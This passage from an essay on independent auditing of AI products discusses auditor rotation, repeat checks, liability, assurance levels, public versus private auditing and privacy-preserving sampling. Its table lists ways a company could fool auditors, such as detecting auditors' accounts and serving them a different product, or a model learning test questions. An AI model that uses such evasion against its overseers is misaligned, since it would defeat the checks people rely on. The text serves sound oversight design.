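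The main objection is that an AI auditor needs months to learn how a company's systems work, so a new random draw every year would waste a lot of money. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Three or four years seems reasonable for a large chatbot developer, provided the company cannot end the assignment early. Qualified firms are also scarce, and some will have worked for the company being audited, so the regulator would have to exclude those before the draw.

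Repeat checks are harder for rare failures than for smoke. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 conversations, an honest auditor has about a 37% chance of finding none in 1,000 trials, so a second team that found two would have no grounds to accuse the first auditor of dishonesty. The second team could instead rescore the first auditor's transcripts or measure something more common. If the auditor reports that the chatbot asks about suicide in 90% of conversations where a user hints at it, and the second team finds 60% in 200 similar conversations, chance cannot explain the gap. Both teams must test the same version, so the company would have to keep a copy running until the repeat check ends.

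Liability is also less clear when a product fails only some of the time. A chatbot that passed a careful audit may still contribute to a death, and a court could not infer from the death that the auditor was careless. In the PIP case, the judges could point to a specific omission. An AI auditor would need similarly concrete duties that a court could check, such as testing the public version and comparing the test logs with the update history. Without such duties, the threat of lawsuits might mainly encourage auditors to write vague reports.

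### What an auditor of an AI product has to see

TÜV Rheinland saw PIP's procedures but not its invoices. Someone auditing AI who reads only policies is in a similar position. The table lists five kinds of access, a fault each could reveal, and a way a dishonest company could get round each kind.

| Access | A fault it could reveal | How a company could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The running product, through ordinary accounts | The public gets a worse version than the one supplied for testing | Recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them differently |
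| All test logs, including failed runs | The company published the best of five attempts | Run the early attempts on a system that keeps no log |
| Incident records and complaints | The same failure keeps happening and nobody has connected the cases | Record incidents as user error |
| Training and update history | The model changed after approval, or learned the test questions | Leave out a change to its standing instructions |
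| Staff, in private | A manager overruled the safety engineer | Choose who speaks to the auditor |

Any one of these can mislead, so the auditor should compare them, as a careful auditor would have compared PIP's gel with its implants. Suppose a company claims to have tested its chatbot in 30,000 conversations with 20 replies each, or 600,000 replies in total. If the model supplier's bill for the test account covers only 90,000 replies, the company can have run at most 4,500 conversations of that length on that account. The auditor could also compare the number of updates that reached customers with the number that have test results. A company can falsify one record fairly easily, but it is much harder to falsify several so that they still agree, especially when another company keeps one of them.

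Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of the most advanced AI developers also get access to the models' internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of how the company makes decisions. The broader the auditor's conclusion, the more of this access they would need. An auditor can estimate from the outside how often a therapy chatbot fails to recognize a suicidal user, but finding out why it fails will usually require the company's own material.

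### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four AI Assurance Levels, according to how confident an outsider can be in the conclusions. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. An auditor working at a higher level takes less on trust and examines the company's systems and processes as a whole.

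AAL-1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced models. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could be sure that the company had not deceived it about anything important.

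A published level would help buyers, because "independently audited" could currently mean that someone read the company's policies for two days or tested its product for six months. But the scale measures how thorough an audit was, not how safe the product is, so a dangerous chatbot could have an AAL-2 audit that correctly found it dangerous. An advertisement could easily make the level look like a safety rating.

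PIP also shows that auditors can catch a dishonest company without reaching the highest level. It may be years before auditors can rule out every possible deception about AI, but they can catch a clumsy one by checking the figures on a company's invoices. Auditors at the lower levels should make such checks now.

The proposal's rules on independence fit the evidence from Gujarat fairly well. Companies and auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body, like the one that oversees American accountants, to oversee AI auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation. They call only for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, although the experiment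 suggests that payment matters a great deal. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

### Public or private auditors

Public inspectors can miss faults too. A public agency found PIP's fraud, but its inspectors discovered the gel only after doctors had noticed the ruptures. Gujarat turned to private auditors because public inspection had disappointed. Government inspectors can also be overworked, badly trained or open to bribes.

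In the nine American regimes that Stein and colleagues compared, public bodies tend to do more of the auditing when the information is sensitive, compliance is expensive to verify, the risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They also tend to do more when a few companies dominate the industry. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could audit management and security and test models from the outside.

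This advice is sensible, but Stein and colleagues compared who audits what and did not measure how well any regime works. An arrangement may have become common because it was cheap. They also estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, and a government would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more.

The best division of work between public and private auditors probably differs between products. A handful of companies make the general-purpose chatbots that most people use, so a public body could realistically test them all itself. Thousands of small companies make machines and toys, and no government will employ enough people to examine every robot arm. For these products, private auditors could do the routine work while public inspectors repeated a random share of it, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Even a small share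 may be enough if auditors lose their licences for filing false reports.

### Trade secrets and patients' privacy

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor who works for two competitors could pass on, even by accident, how one of them trains its models. Somebody could also steal a copy of a model from an auditor's computer. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets under controlled conditions with financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. An AI company could let a few named people read sensitive documents on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If that is still too risky, it could use a program that analyses the material and passes on only a summary, though the auditor would then have to check the program.

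Secrecy is a weak objection to most of the tests an auditor of chatbots, toys or robots needs, because the auditor only has to run the product, not take a copy of the model. Incident records may be embarrassing, but that doesn't make them trade secrets. If the company and the auditor disagree about what counts as secret, someone other than the company should decide, because PIP would surely have called its purchase of gel confidential.

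Patients' privacy is a stronger objection, because the people in the conversations did not agree to an audit and would be the ones harmed by a leak. Removing names is not always enough, since someone who writes about a divorce, a rare illness and a job at the village school may still be easy to recognise.

The auditor can make the audit much less intrusive by reading few conversations. If about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contained no harmful reply, the upper confidence bound on the share of conversations with one would be one in 1,000. A sample of 3,000 is only one conversation for every 400 people who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal intent on ChatGPT in a single week. An automated judge could score the sample on the company's own computers, so that clinicians read only the conversations it flagged and perhaps a hundred others to check its accuracy.

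The company must not choose the sample. It could number every conversation as it happens, and the auditor could then request a random selection by number. If the company said that 40 of them no longer existed, the auditor would need to find out whether users or the company had deleted them.
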